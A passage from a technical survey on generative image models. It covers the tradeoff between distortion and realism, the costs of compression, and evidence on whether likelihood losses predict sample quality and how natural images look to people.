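| Random draw that ignores Y | 1 | 2.0 |

The posterior mean has the lowest error, but its values cluster more closely around zero than real values do. An ideal observer who saw one value at a time could correctly judge whether it was real about 58% of the time. With 3,072 independent values, as many as in a small colour image, the observer would almost never be wrong, because the squares of the posterior mean's values would average near 0.5, instead of 1 for real values.

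The last three outputs all have exactly the distribution of X, so they are equally realistic, but their errors differ greatly. Rescaling adds only 0.086 to the lowest possible error, while drawing a random plausible original doubles it. The error doubles because the original and the random draw are independent samples from the same posterior distribution. Each has an average squared distance of 0.5 from the posterior mean, so the average squared distance between them is 1.0.

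Blau and Michaeli use the same argument for images to prove that perfect realism never requires more than twice the lowest possible squared error, a drop of about 3 dB in PSNR.

Freirich, Michaeli and Meir (2021), in *A Theory of the Distortion-Perception Tradeoff in Wasserstein Space*, found the exact curve for squared error. They measure realism by the Wasserstein-2 distance. To calculate it, one pairs the items of two distributions so that the average squared difference within pairs is as small as possible, and takes the square root of that average. The lowest error for a realism distance of P is

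D(P) = D* + (P* − P)²

D* is the error of the posterior mean, and P* is the distance between the posterior mean's distribution and the real distribution. The formula holds for P up to P*, beyond which the error stays at D*. In the example, D* is 0.5. For two Gaussians with the same mean, the Wasserstein-2 distance is the difference between their standard deviations, so P* = 1 − √0.5 = 0.293. Perfect realism (P = 0) therefore gives an error of 0.5 + 0.293² = 0.586, the same as the rescaled output. Closing half the distance raises the error to only 0.521, a quarter of the full increase.

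The formula follows from splitting the error into D*, which no program can avoid, and the average squared difference between the output and the posterior mean. The posterior means are at distance P* from the real distribution, so outputs at distance P from it must be at least P* − P away from the posterior means.

Freirich and colleagues also prove that a weighted average of the two extreme outputs is optimal at every point in between. They tested this by averaging images from two enlargement programs, EDSR and ESRGAN. EDSR had the lowest error of the 12 programs they compared, while ESRGAN aims for realism. A mixture with 12% EDSR had almost the same error as SRGAN, an older realism-oriented program, but a better realism score. They computed this score by comparing the statistics of small patches, without human raters.

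### The SRGAN opinion study

Evidence from people came before the theory. In *Photo-Realistic Single Image Super-Resolution Using a Generative Adversarial Network*, Ledig, Theis and colleagues (2016) trained two versions of a program to enlarge photographs fourfold in width and height. SRResNet minimised squared error, while SRGAN minimised a distance between network features plus an adversarial loss, which rewards outputs that a second network classifies as real photographs.

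Twenty-six people graded the results from 1 (bad) to 5 (excellent). Each graded 1,128 images after seeing examples of what should count as a 1 and a 5. The table shows the results for 100 photographs from a standard test set.

| Method | PSNR (dB) | Mean opinion score |
|---|---|---|
| Repeating each pixel | 25.02 | 1.11 |
| Bicubic interpolation | 25.94 | 1.47 |
| SRCNN | 26.68 | 1.87 |
| SelfExSR | 26.83 | 1.89 |
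| ESPCN | 27.02 | 2.01 |
| DRCN | 27.21 | 2.12 |
| SRResNet | 27.58 | 2.29 |
| SRGAN | 25.16 | 3.56 |
| Original photographs | – | 4.46 |

Among the first seven methods, a higher PSNR always goes with a higher opinion score, but SRGAN breaks this pattern. Its PSNR is barely above that of repeating each pixel, yet its opinion score is more than a point above SRResNet's. SRGAN's PSNR is 2.4 dB lower than SRResNet's, so its squared error is about 1.75 times as large, which is within the theory's factor of two.

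The researchers also varied the loss on a set of 14 photographs. Replacing squared error with a feature distance raised the opinion score from 2.98 to 3.15. Adding the adversarial loss to squared error instead raised it to 3.43, and the best combination of a feature distance and the adversarial loss reached 3.72. In this small test, rewarding realism directly helped more than choosing a better distance. On another set, of only five photographs, the differences between losses were too small to show which was best.

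The participants graded quality, not faithfulness to the original, so the study does not show that SRGAN's details were correct. Ledig and colleagues warn that programs that invent fine detail may be less suitable for medicine or surveillance.

### Compression adds a third quantity

A restoration program has no control over what information the degraded image contains, but in lossy compression an encoder sees the original and chooses what to send. A decoder then produces an image from those bits, so bit rate becomes a third quantity alongside distortion and realism. Blau and Michaeli (2019), in *Rethinking Lossy Compression*, define R(D, P) as the smallest amount of information, in bits, that the output must carry about the original to keep distortion within D and the realism divergence within P. They prove that, under mild conditions, requiring perfect realism raises the bit rate needed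 for at least some levels of distortion. With squared error, perfect realism needs no extra bits if the error is allowed to double.

The cost depends heavily on the bit rate. Wang, Bi and Zhang (2026), in *Training-Free Rate-Distortion-Perception Traversal With Diffusion*, give the formula for a single Gaussian value. With variance 1, it gives these errors:

| Bits per value | Lowest squared error | Lowest squared error with perfect realism |
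|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.871 | 1.280 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.586 |
| 2 | 0.0625 | 0.0635 |

The errors at half a bit are the same as in the restoration example, because the noisy value Y carries exactly half a bit of information about X. The extra error from making the output realistic is large at a tenth of a bit per value and almost disappears at two bits.

Blau and Michaeli demonstrated the tradeoff between accuracy and realism by training 98 pairs of encoders and decoders on handwritten digits. With two bits per digit, the encoder can send only four different messages. A decoder trained for low error returned one of four blurry shapes. A decoder trained for both low error and realism used random noise to draw a different, clean digit each time, but most were the wrong digit. Adding a feature distance to the squared error weakened the tradeoff somewhat but did not remove it.

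### Choosing the balance at run time

With older programs, changing the balance between accuracy and realism usually meant retraining, but several methods from 2026 let the user choose the balance for each run. The compression method by Wang and colleagues sends a noisy copy of the image, and an existing diffusion model removes the noise. The noise level sets the bit rate, and a number between 0 and 1 moves the result from low error to high realism. They prove that the method reaches the theoretical optimum for a single Gaussian value if it encodes many such values together, but the evidence for photographs comes from experiments.

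In *Flow Map Denoisers*, Zilberstein, Mardani and Segarra (2026) do something similar for restoration, using one network with one setting that adjusts the balance between accuracy and realism. In one test, they removed 90% of the pixels from photographs of animal faces. Moving the setting from one end to the other lowered the PSNR from 24.99 to 23.23 dB and improved the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), a comparison of real and generated images in which lower is better, from 13.49 to 9.11. When the task was to fill in a large missing square, the results did not always move steadily from accurate to realistic. Their proof of optimality also covers only a simple Gaussian case.

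The most realistic setting is not always the most useful. *Bridging Restoration and Generation in One-step Diffusion for Real-World Image Super-Resolution* (2026) describes CHARIOT, a program that enlarges images and has a similar control from 0 to 1. At 0, the outputs were closest to the originals but lacked fine detail. Perceptual scores were best near 0.6. At 0.9, details such as leaf veins still looked plausible but no longer matched the original, so the paper recommends staying at or below 0.6.

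### Does a divergence measure what people see?

The theorems define realism as a match between the distributions of outputs and real images, but people usually judge one image at a time. Blau and Michaeli acknowledge that the question of which measure of divergence between distributions best relates to human perception is "a subject of ongoing research", but they say their results hold for nearly any divergence.

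Hamdi, Wagner and Gündüz (2025), in *The Rate-Distortion-Perception Trade-Off with Algorithmic Realism*, argue that divergences are "arguably mismatched to human perception" because people quickly spot a flaw in a single image but miss many differences between large collections. For instance, people could not tell natural images in general from images drawn from a very large but fixed set. Theis (2024), in *What makes an image realistic?*, also notes that a divergence evaluates a whole distribution and does not score individual images.

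This objection affects the size of the tradeoff more than its shape. Suppose d measures how much better than chance people can tell outputs from real images. Loosening the limit on distortion still cannot raise the lowest achievable d, and the curve is still convex, because the proof does not depend on a perfect observer. However, d can now be zero even when the distributions differ. A portrait restorer that never drew freckles would produce the wrong distribution, but people who saw one portrait at a time might never notice. For human viewers, convincing realism may therefore require giving up less accuracy than the formulas suggest, and sometimes none.

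Hamdi and colleagues replace the divergence with a critic that inspects individual outputs, or batches of them, and applies every test a computer could carry out. For a string of a million coin tosses, one such test is whether the longest run of heads is close to 20, which is typical of fair tosses. Strings that people make up usually have shorter runs. Even with this critic, Hamdi and colleagues find the same optimal balance between bit rate and distortion as when they require perfect realism.

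The critic changes how a compression system can achieve it. Under the strictest divergence requirement, the encoder and decoder need a large supply of shared random numbers, which practical systems have never seemed to need. With the critic, the encoder and decoder need no shared random numbers unless the critic examines impractically large batches. The result applies to long sequences of independent symbols, which are much simpler than photographs. But a system that satisfies this critic would also satisfy a less demanding one, such as a human viewer.

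## How much a low likelihood loss guarantees about samples

Images generated from scratch have no original to match, so people can judge them only for realism. In theory, negative log-likelihood should be a good guide to realism, because lowering it brings the KL divergence between the real images and the model closer to zero. At zero, the model's samples follow the same distribution as real images, so even an ideal observer can only guess which images are real.

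No trained model reaches zero divergence from the data distribution. Theis and colleagues warn that intuitions from this limiting case can be misleading for images with many pixels, and a short calculation shows why.

### How close to zero is close enough?

Pinsker's inequality connects the KL divergence to the total variation distance:

TV ≤ √(KL/2)

The divergence here is in nats and covers the whole image. The ideal observer is right with probability 1/2 + TV/2, so a success rate of at most 55% requires a TV of at most 0.1. Pinsker's inequality guarantees this if the divergence is at most 2 × 0.1² = 0.02 nats per image. Spread over the 3,072 values of a 32 by 32 colour image, that is about 0.000009 bits per dimension. Researchers often report losses to two decimal places, where the smallest step, 0.01 bits per dimension, is about 21 nats per image.

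*Outlier-robust Mean Estimation near the Breakdown Point via Sum-of-Squares* (2024) points out that Pinsker's inequality gives no information once the KL divergence reaches 2 nats, because its bound on TV is then at least 1, and TV can never exceed 1. For larger divergences, the paper gives the Bretagnolle–Huber inequality, TV ≤ √(1 − e^(−KL)), whose bound always stays below 1. The table uses the tighter of the two bounds.

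| KL divergence per image (nats) | Bits per dimension at 32 by 32 | Highest possible success rate of an ideal observer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.000009 | 55% |
| 0.5 | 0.0002 | 75% |
| 2 | 0.0009 | 96.5% |
| 4.61 | 0.002 | 99.7% |
| 21.3 | 0.01 | practically 100% |

In the last row, the inequality promises only that the observer will make at least one mistake in about seven billion images.

These figures are guarantees and do not predict how samples will look. For example, a collection might contain photographs of the same plain grey wall that differ only in faint random grain. If the grain is independent in each value and follows a bell-shaped curve, a model that makes it 9% too strong has a divergence of about 21 nats per image. An ideal observer who measured the grain over the whole image could tell the model's samples from the photographs more than 99.9% of the time, but most people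 would see a grey wall in both cases.

The ideal observer can also reach the limit set by the guarantee even when no picture looks wrong. If half of all real photographs showed outdoor scenes and a model generated them 60% of the time, with no other fault, the divergence would be 0.02 nats. The observer would be right 55% of the time by answering "generated" for every outdoor scene.

Trained models have losses far above the range where the guarantee is useful. For 8 by 8 images, the curve that Henighan and colleagues fitted predicts that a model with a billion parameters has a loss about 4 nats per image above the entropy. They call models at this level nearly perfect, but with a gap of 4 nats an ideal observer could still tell samples from real images more than 99% of the time. For 32 by 32 images, the predicted gap for a model of the same size is about 360 nats. They estimate that reducing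 the gap to 1 nat would take 2.7 × 10²⁶ petaflop-days of computing (a petaflop-day is a day of work at 10¹⁵ operations per second).

An extrapolation that long is very uncertain. Nobody could confirm from the loss that a model had come close enough, either, without knowing the entropy almost exactly. Henighan and colleagues estimated it at 2.20 and 2.21 nats per dimension in two of their fits, and even this difference amounts to about 30 nats per image.

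### A good loss with terrible samples

The guarantee is weak because some models with low losses really do produce terrible samples. Theis and colleagues show this with an argument that they credit to van den Oord and Dambre. Take a good image model with distribution g(x) and a useless one, s(x), that generates only static. Combine them into a model that uses the useless one 99% of the time:

m(x) = 0.01·g(x) + 0.99·s(x)

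Neither term can be negative, so m(x) is at least 0.01·g(x) for every image. Taking negative logarithms gives

−log m(x) ≤ −log g(x) + log 100

The loss therefore rises by at most log 100, or 4.61 nats per image, which is about 0.002 bits per dimension for a 32 by 32 colour image. Theis and colleagues note that the losses of different models on CIFAR-10 can differ by thousands of nats. The mixture could easily have a lower loss than a respectable competing model even if 99 of every 100 images it generated were noise.

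The penalty is small because the loss depends only on the probabilities of real images. Making every real image 100 times less probable adds 4.61 nats to the loss per image, whatever the image size, while the total loss grows with the number of values in the image. For a colour image of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels, the penalty is about 0.000002 bits per dimension.

This example also shows that no general guarantee can be much stronger. If g matched real images exactly, an ideal observer would identify the mixture's outputs with 99.5% accuracy, close to the 99.7% limit for a divergence of 4.61 nats.

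The mixture would still be useful for other tasks, as Theis and colleagues point out. Suppose it receives the top half of a photograph and has to fill in the rest. Static almost never looks like half a photograph, so the model assigns nearly all the probability to the good component, and the completion is as good as that component can make it. A few real pixels are enough to outweigh the 99-to-1 weighting toward static, so the terrible samples appear only when the model has to start from nothing.

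If stored training photographs replace the static, the loss again rises by at most 4.61 nats, but 99% of the samples look real. Samples can therefore range from awful to excellent with almost no change in the loss.

### Excellent samples with a terrible loss

A model could also just store the training photographs and output one at random. Every sample would be a real photograph, but the model would assign zero probability to any photograph it had not stored, so its loss on new images would be infinite.

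Theis and colleagues describe a milder version that adds imperceptible noise to the stored photographs, which gives every possible image some probability. The loss on new photographs is then finite but still very large. For example, if the noise has a standard deviation of one brightness level and a new photograph typically differs from its closest stored match by 30 levels per value, the loss is about 650 bits per dimension, compared with 8 for a model that gives every level equal probability.

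An ideal observer who knew the table's contents would recognise nearly every output as coming from the table, since a new photograph from the real distribution would almost never be in it. A person who saw the outputs one at a time would have no reason to suspect that they came from a table.

The loss can be infinite even when an ideal observer does hardly better than chance at telling real images from generated ones. Suppose one photograph in a thousand shows a flamingo, and a model matches the real distribution except that it never generates flamingos. The total variation distance is 0.001, so the observer is right 50.05% of the time. The KL divergence is infinite, because the model gives zero probability to images that do occur. *Minimum KL-divergence on complements of L₁ balls* (2012) states more generally that for any total variation distance above zero, there are two distributions at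 that distance with an infinite KL divergence. A low KL divergence therefore guarantees a low total variation distance, but the converse is false.

### Which mistakes the loss punishes

In each of these examples, the loss penalises missing images heavily and bad samples lightly. *How (Not) to Train Your Generative Model* (Huszár, 2015) traces this to the direction of the KL divergence. Likelihood training minimises KL(p‖q), the average of log(p(x)/q(x)) over real images, which grows without limit as the model's probability q(x) for a real image approaches zero. The reverse divergence, KL(q‖p), averages log(q(x)/p(x)) over the model's samples, so it grows without limit when the model generates images that never occur.

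A model that generates static half the time and perfect photographs the other half has a KL(p‖q) of log 2, or 0.69 nats, and an infinite KL(q‖p). If half of all photographs are taken in the daytime, a model that generates only daytime photographs has an infinite KL(p‖q) and a KL(q‖p) of log 2.

The difference matters most when a model is too simple to match the data. Suppose the data are numbers in two equally large clusters, centred on −4 and 4, each with a standard deviation of 1. The model is a single Gaussian, which has only one peak. The table compares the Gaussian that minimises KL(p‖q) with one that covers only the right-hand cluster, which is nearly the best choice for KL(q‖p).

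| Fitted Gaussian | KL(p‖q), which likelihood training reduces | KL(q‖p) |
|---|---|---|
| Mean 0, standard deviation 4.12 | 0.72 | 2.10 |
| Mean 4, standard deviation 1 | 15.3 | 0.69 |

Likelihood training yields the wide Gaussian, which covers both clusters and the gap between them. About 37% of its samples fall between −2 and 2, where only 2% of the data lie. The narrow Gaussian produces only plausible values, but none from the left-hand cluster. Theis and colleagues showed the same effect in two dimensions. Their likelihood fit spread over all the data, while two other training objectives produced a Gaussian that fitted one cluster well and did not cover the rest.

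Huszár argues that KL(q‖p) is closer to how people judge samples. He assumes that a sample looks worse the more it surprises the viewer, with surprise measured as −log of the probability the viewer gives it, and that viewers have learned the true probabilities. Minimising surprise alone would be best achieved by always returning the single most probable image, so he adds a reward for variety, which gives KL(q‖p). The first assumption is doubtful because a probable image need not look natural. KL(q‖p) is also impractical as a training loss because calculating it requires the true probability of each generated image.

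Huszár describes a further problem with models that generate an image one value at a time. During training, the model predicts each value from real preceding values, but during generation it predicts from values it has already generated. After one unlikely value, the sequence so far is unlike any in the training data, and the model often fails to recover.

Even rare errors add up over thousands of steps. If a model gave absurd colours a total probability of 0.1% at each of 3,072 steps, about 95% of its images would contain at least one absurd colour. This would raise the loss by only about 0.0014 bits per dimension.

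Huszár concluded that likelihood is the wrong objective for generating realistic samples. However, both divergences are zero when the model matches the data, so his argument is weaker for models flexible enough to fit both clusters without placing probability between them.

### When likelihood did predict what people saw

An earlier experiment found that likelihood and human judgement agreed well. *How Sensitive Is the Human Visual System to the Local Statistics of Natural Images?* (Gerhard, Wichmann and Bethge, 2013) tested statistical models of greyscale patches a few pixels wide. Each trial showed two textures side by side for about three seconds, one made of 64 patches from real photographs and the other of 64 patches from a model. Participants chose the one they thought was real and were immediately told whether they were right.

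Every increase in likelihood made the models' patches harder to tell from real ones. Sixteen people tried to tell real patches from those of four models, and were right 96%, 94%, 71% and 67% of the time, in order of increasing likelihood. Twelve people did the same for four versions of a stronger model, and their accuracy fell from 65% for the version with the lowest likelihood to 56% for the one with the highest.

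Follow-up experiments suggest why. Real patches vary a lot in contrast because some come from flat sky and others from sharp edges. The models with higher likelihoods reproduced this variation better, and people relied on it heavily. When Gerhard and colleagues gave the model patches the same spread of contrast as the real ones, the order changed. Three of the four retested models were about equally easy to detect, at 74% on average, while the model with the second-lowest likelihood was the hardest, at 62%. When they reduced all patches to pure black and white, leaving only the shapes, the order disappeared.

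Likelihood therefore predicted human accuracy because the feature that improved likelihood most was also the most visible. The method also favoured agreement between likelihood and human judgement, because the researchers made the model patches by rearranging the content of real patches in ways that left their probability under the model unchanged. If a model had put most of its probability on static, people would probably not have noticed. Theis and colleagues, whose paper shares an author with this study, add that all the models had been trained to minimise KL(p‖q), and that the relationship might not hold for models trained in other ways.

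### Lower loss and better samples as models grow

The examples with static and stored photographs show what a low loss can't guarantee. But nobody builds a model to generate static 99% of the time, so these examples are weak evidence of what training usually produces.

Training would also quickly correct that fault in a model that predicts one pixel at a time. Nearly all of the extra 4.61 nats would come from the first few pixels, before it became clear that the image was not random static, and the error there would be large and easy to reduce. Small errors spread over thousands of steps are a more realistic danger, because each one adds so little to the loss.

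Researchers can test whether a lower loss goes with better samples in practice by training the same design at several sizes and comparing the losses with the images. The loss falls predictably as model size increases. For example, *Spectral Reach* (2026) finds that the loss of next-pixel models on test images follows a power law in model size, as the training loss does.

*Fluid* (2024) compares four designs for generating images from text, at sizes from 150 million to 3 billion parameters. All four compress the image into 256 codes, called tokens, and train a network to predict the missing ones. In two designs each token is one of 8,192 fixed options, and in the other two it is a list of continuous numbers. For each kind of token, one design fills in the tokens row by row and the other does so in random order.

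The loss on new images fell steadily as models got larger in all four designs. With continuous tokens in random order, the samples also improved. Across sizes of these models, the loss had a correlation of 0.92 with FID, for which lower is better, and −0.93 with GenEval, which tests whether the image shows what the prompt asked for. But with fixed tokens in row order, both scores stopped improving at around 1 billion parameters, although the loss kept falling.

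The paper attributes the poor appearance of images made from fixed tokens largely to the compression, which discards detail. For example, even the largest of these models produced a corgi with asymmetrical eyes. The network's loss measures only how well it predicts the tokens, so the loss can approach its minimum without the network restoring the lost detail.

The correlations come from only a few model sizes. The researchers also tuned the sampling settings separately for FID and GenEval, so the images were not plain samples from the distribution that the loss evaluates. The network predicts continuous tokens with a small diffusion model trained on denoising error instead of an exact likelihood. A later model with 10.5 billion parameters had a better FID than the 3-billion version (6.16 against 6.41) but a slightly lower GenEval score (0.69 against 0.70).

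Other large models show a similar pattern. *FlexTok* (2025) reports that growing a token-predicting model from 113 million to 3.06 billion parameters lowered the loss and clearly improved FID. *Scaling Rectified Flow Transformers for High-Resolution Image Synthesis* (2024), the paper behind Stable Diffusion 3, describes models of up to 8 billion parameters that train on a form of denoising error. Their loss on new images was "highly correlated" with human preference and with automatic tests of how well images match their prompts, so the paper recommends this loss as a simple, general measure of performance.

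That recommendation applies to models that share a loss and a compression method. Changing the compression changes what the network has to predict, so a model with a higher loss may produce better images. The same paper found that compressing images less made prediction harder but allowed better final quality. A lower loss may also not mean better samples when the loss function changes. *Self-conditioned Embedding Diffusion for Text Generation* (2022) notes that training image diffusion models directly on a bound on their likelihood does not reliably improve samples, and many diffusion models use a reweighted loss instead.

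In the most direct recent test of likelihood, *Rethinking Generative Image Pretraining*, Yan, Liang and colleagues (2025) trained next-pixel models on 32 by 32 images without compressing them first. For each of several computing budgets, they varied model size and the amount of training data to find the best combination. To measure sample quality, they had the models complete the bottom half of photographs and compared the results with real images using a Fréchet distance, which works like FID but with features from a newer network.

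Both the loss and the quality of the completions improved predictably with computing power. For a run with five times the previous maximum computing power, the forecast distance was 244 and the measured distance was 240.

But the model with the lowest loss for a given compute budget did not produce the best completions. According to the fitted curves, if the budget grows a hundredfold, reaching the lowest loss takes a model about 13 times larger and 8 times more data, while getting the best completions takes a model about 10 times larger and 10 times more data. A team that chose by loss alone would train a somewhat oversized model on too few images.

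Yan and colleagues did not use human raters, and a completion test can miss poor samples. The mixture that generates static 99% of the time would pass it, because it would use its good component to complete half a real photograph.

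## Whether the loss on a single image tracks how natural it looks

A model's loss on a dataset is the average of its losses on the individual images. The loss on a single image depends mostly on how simple the image is, not on how natural it looks. A blurred photograph, for example, usually has a lower loss than a sharp one. This makes the loss an unreliable way to judge a picture without human raters or an original for comparison.

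### Why the most probable item is not typical

Suppose a coin lands heads 60% of the time and someone tosses it 1,000 times. Heads is more likely than tails on every toss, so the most likely sequence is 1,000 heads. It is about 3 × 10⁷⁰ times as likely as any particular sequence of 600 heads and 400 tails. But its probability is only about 10⁻²²², so nobody will ever see it. There are about 5 × 10²⁹⁰ sequences with exactly 600 heads, and their combined probability is 2.6%. About 95% of the time, the number of heads is between 570 and 630.

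The losses show the same pattern. The entropy of 1,000 tosses is 971 bits, and nearly every sequence the coin produces has a loss within about 20 bits of that. The all-heads sequence has a loss of only 737 bits. For this coin, a loss far below the average is as suspicious as one far above it.

Theis notes that distributions of natural images generally give flat, featureless pictures a high probability. A plain grey picture can be more probable than any particular street scene, but street scenes as a group are far more common because there are so many more possible ones.

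### Blurred photographs and cartoons

Karczewski, Heinonen and Garg (2024), in *Diffusion Models as Cartoonists*, searched for the images to which diffusion models give the highest density, the counterpart of probability for continuous values. Diffusion models often generate an image by removing some noise at each step and adding a little fresh noise, which keeps the results varied. The paper's sampler does this down to a chosen noise level, then adds no fresh noise in the remaining steps.

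If images followed a Gaussian distribution, this method would find the most probable clean image for the noisy image at which it switched. For real images, it gives a good approximation. In a test on CIFAR-10, the researchers compared its results with 512 ordinary samples at each of several noise levels, and none of those samples was as probable.

The high-density images looked nearly blank when the sampler switched at a high noise level, like cartoon drawings at a moderate level, and like blurred photographs at a low level. The training data contained no cartoons. For a model of faces, the average loss was 1.01 bits per dimension for ordinary samples and −4.01 for the high-density images. The loss can be negative here because a density can exceed 1. Each image has 196,608 values, so the gap is almost a million bits per image.

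The researchers also blurred real photographs from the same collection of faces, FFHQ. Blurring always raised the likelihood, and stronger blur raised it more. They then compared each image's likelihood with its file size as a PNG, a lossless format in which simpler pictures take up less space. The correlation was 97%, with smaller files having higher likelihoods.

This result makes sense because a negative log-likelihood in bits is the length of a compressed file. In a blurred photograph or a flat cartoon, each pixel is easy to predict from its neighbours, so both the model and the PNG format need few bits. However, the 97% comes from 192 faces at seven levels of blur, including no blur. Six out of seven images were blurred, and blur changes both quantities. The correlation among unblurred photographs is probably lower.

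### Higher likelihood for unfamiliar images

Earlier researchers had hoped to use likelihood to recognise images unlike those in the training data. *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2018) tested this with a model trained on CIFAR-10, a set of animal and vehicle photographs. The model's loss was 3.46 bits per dimension on new CIFAR-10 photographs but only 2.39 on photographs of house numbers, which were absent from its training data. The difference is about 3,300 bits per image.

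A model trained on pictures of clothing likewise gave a higher likelihood to handwritten digits than to clothing. The researchers found the same effect in three families of generative models, and stopping the training early did not prevent it. However, a model trained on house numbers did not give a higher likelihood to the pictures of animals and vehicles.

For a simplified type of model, Nalisnick and colleagues traced the effect partly to the variance of the data. Suppose a model has learned that values follow a bell-shaped curve with a standard deviation of 1. New values from that curve have an average loss of 1.42 nats. Values with the same mean but a standard deviation of 0.5 have an average loss of 1.04 nats, because more of them fall near the peak. Data that vary less can therefore have a lower loss than the data the model learned from.

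### Comparing the model with other explanations

One response is to count a picture as realistic if its loss is typical, meaning close to the entropy, rather than low. This rule rejects 1,000 heads in a row, but it accepts 600 heads followed by 400 tails, which people would not believe came from random tosses. It accepts that sequence because it has the same probability as any other with 600 heads.

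Theis gives a similar example with images of random static. If the pixel values are independent and Gaussian, the loss depends only on their overall magnitude. Adjusting a picture until its loss was typical would change its contrast but would not turn it into static. A typical loss is therefore necessary for realism but not sufficient.

He argues that the loss measures the wrong probability for judging realism. It measures how probable a picture would be if it came from P, the distribution of real images. An observer instead needs to know how probable it is that the picture came from P, which also depends on the other ways the picture could have been produced.

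His proposed measure, which he calls a universal critic, is

U(x) = −log P(x) − K(x)

K(x) is the Kolmogorov complexity of x, the length in bits of the shortest computer program that outputs x. A high score means that x is much easier to describe than we would expect if it came from P. The table applies the formula to the biased coin, assuming that a program of at most 100 bits can output a simple pattern.

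| Sequence of 1,000 tosses | Loss in bits | Shortest description in bits | Critic's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary run with 600 heads | 971 | about 971 | near 0 |
| All heads | 737 | under 100 | over 600 |
| 600 heads, then 400 tails | 971 | under 100 | over 850 |
| Ordinary run of a fair coin, with 500 heads | 1,029 | about 1,000 | about 30 |

The critic detects all three impostors, although their losses are below, equal to and above that of the ordinary run.

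K(x) is also the negative logarithm of a mixture of all the distributions that a computer can calculate, with more weight on simpler ones. The critic therefore compares how well P and other processes explain a picture. It rejects a blank image and an image of pure static, because a simple process other than P could produce either one. It accepts a photograph copied from a training set, because the description of a process that returns stored photographs would have to include all of them. Theis considers this correct, since a person who saw only one such photograph could not object to it either.

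The critic can also examine several images together. For a batch of B images from a generator with distribution q, its average score per image is at most KL(q‖P) and at least

KL(q‖P) − (1/B)·log(1/π)

where log(1/π) is the number of bits needed to describe the generator. As the batch grows, this cost is spread over more images, so the critic can detect generators that are harder to describe. In the limit it measures KL(q‖P), the divergence that Huszár thought closest to human judgement. Theis argues that human raters are somewhere between the two extremes, because they see a stream of pictures and remember some of them.

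No program can calculate Kolmogorov complexity in general, so the universal critic is a theoretical standard. It would also reject pictures for flaws that no person could see. Theis cites 2020 work by Serrà and colleagues that replaced K(x) with a rough substitute, the size of a compressed file such as a PNG. With this correction, the models' tendency to give unfamiliar images a higher likelihood almost disappeared. How to turn the critic into a practical training loss is still an open question.

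### Upside-down eyes and swapped shadows

*Do Generative Priors Align with Human Naturalness Perception?* (Fukiage, 2026) compared human ratings with losses from 25 openly available generators, 16 for images and 9 for video. To calculate a loss for a picture, Fukiage added noise to it at 100 levels (50 for the video models), with 20 random draws at each level, and averaged the model's prediction errors.

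The pictures came in pairs, an original and an altered version. In 140 portraits, Fukiage turned the eyes and mouth upside down in place. This change makes an upright face look grotesque but is hard to notice when the whole picture is upside down. The effect is called the Thatcher illusion, after a 1980 demonstration with a photograph of Margaret Thatcher. Each face appeared both upright and upside down, giving 280 pairs.

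Another 288 pairs showed computer-rendered objects above a floor. In the altered versions, two objects had swapped shadows, two objects had swapped reflections, or the middle object was mirrored, so that light appeared to fall on it from the wrong side. All the changes only rearranged parts of the original picture.

Participants rated one picture at a time, with no time limit, from 1 (very unnatural) to 5 (natural). Fukiage excluded people whose answers had little in common with everyone else's, leaving 143 raters for the faces and 105 for the scenes. Each face had about 36 ratings and each scene about 26. The instructions told participants what kind of fault to look for, such as a shadow that did not match its object, so the ratings measure how wrong that kind of fault looks rather than people's first impression of a picture.

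The table shows how losses correlated with ratings. A value of 1 would mean perfect agreement and 0 no relationship.

| Comparison | Faces | Rendered scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Loss and unnaturalness of original pictures, median model | 0.24 | −0.15 |
| Loss and unnaturalness of altered pictures, median model | −0.09 | −0.20 |
| Rise in loss and fall in rating within a pair, median model | 0.75 | 0.33 |
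| Rise in loss and fall in rating within a pair, best model | 0.84 | 0.64 |

The loss on a single picture was almost unrelated to how natural it looked to people. Within a pair, however, the change in loss correlated positively with the change in rating for all 25 models.

Part of the result for faces comes from the large difference between upright and upside-down faces. On a common scale, the alteration had an average effect of 2.73 on people's ratings of upright faces and 1.09 on their ratings of upside-down ones. For the median model, the effects were 2.24 and 0.84, so the losses reproduced the Thatcher illusion. After Fukiage removed the average differences between types of alteration, the highest correlation was 0.53 for faces and 0.62 for scenes, so the models could still predict, to some extent, which faces people would find most disturbing.

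Five standard metrics that compare a picture with its original, including SSIM and LPIPS, did much worse, with a median correlation of 0.10 for faces and 0.25 for scenes. Distances between the features of image-recognition networks came closer. The best five networks had a median of 0.66 for faces and 0.49 for scenes, compared with 0.82 and 0.60 for the best five generators. Fukiage gave the networks an advantage by choosing the layer of each one that best matched the ratings. A distance between features measures how much a picture has changed, but not whether the change made it worse.

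Stable Diffusion 1.5 reached 0.83 on the faces, and a model trained only on ImageNet, a general collection of labelled photographs, reached 0.58. Neither had been trained to satisfy human preferences, so much of the agreement can come from learning to model images. People's choices of which pictures to collect may also have contributed.

### Why subtraction helps

Suppose differences in hair and background make the losses of portraits vary by 100 units, while turning the eyes upside down adds 5. Comparing the losses of different portraits would mostly reflect their hair and backgrounds. Subtracting the loss of each original from that of its altered version removes the effect of hair and background and leaves the 5 units. Fukiage also added the same random noise to both versions, so that differences in noise would not affect the comparison.

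The formula for the universal critic suggests a further reason why the comparison works best when neither picture is simpler than the other. A short instruction can turn one version of a picture into the other, so both have nearly the same Kolmogorov complexity. Subtracting one critic score from the other therefore almost cancels the complexity terms and leaves the difference in negative log-likelihood. A diffusion loss only approximates the negative log-likelihood.

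Fukiage removed a shadow from a picture, which made the picture simpler but the scene physically wrong. The loss fell for every model tested. When two shadows were swapped instead, the loss rose for the more capable models.

Standard distortions gave a similar result. Fukiage compared the losses of five models with human quality ratings on CSIQ, an older collection of distorted photographs. For added noise, a larger rise in loss went with a worse rating. For blur, JPEG compression and reduced contrast, the relationship was reversed. These distortions remove detail, which makes a picture easier to predict even as it looks worse. Subtracting the original image's loss does not fix this.

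### Where people and models disagree

Models did not always react to the same faults as people, even when the two pictures were equally complex. But both models and people were sensitive to the wrong shadow under a teapot, whose spout and handle make its direction obvious. Neither reacted much when two copies of a complicated knot, turned in different directions, swapped shadows. Those shadows were just as wrong, but the error was harder to see.

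The models differed most clearly from people on the colour of reflections. People found even a slightly wrong colour very unnatural, and a completely wrong colour only a little worse. For a cube, the average effect on ratings was 1.73 for a small colour shift and 2.25 for a large one, on the same kind of scale as before. For the best five models, the median effect was 0.48 for the small shift and 2.48 for the large one. People seem to have treated any visible mismatch as an error, whereas the effect for the models depended much more on the size of the mismatch.

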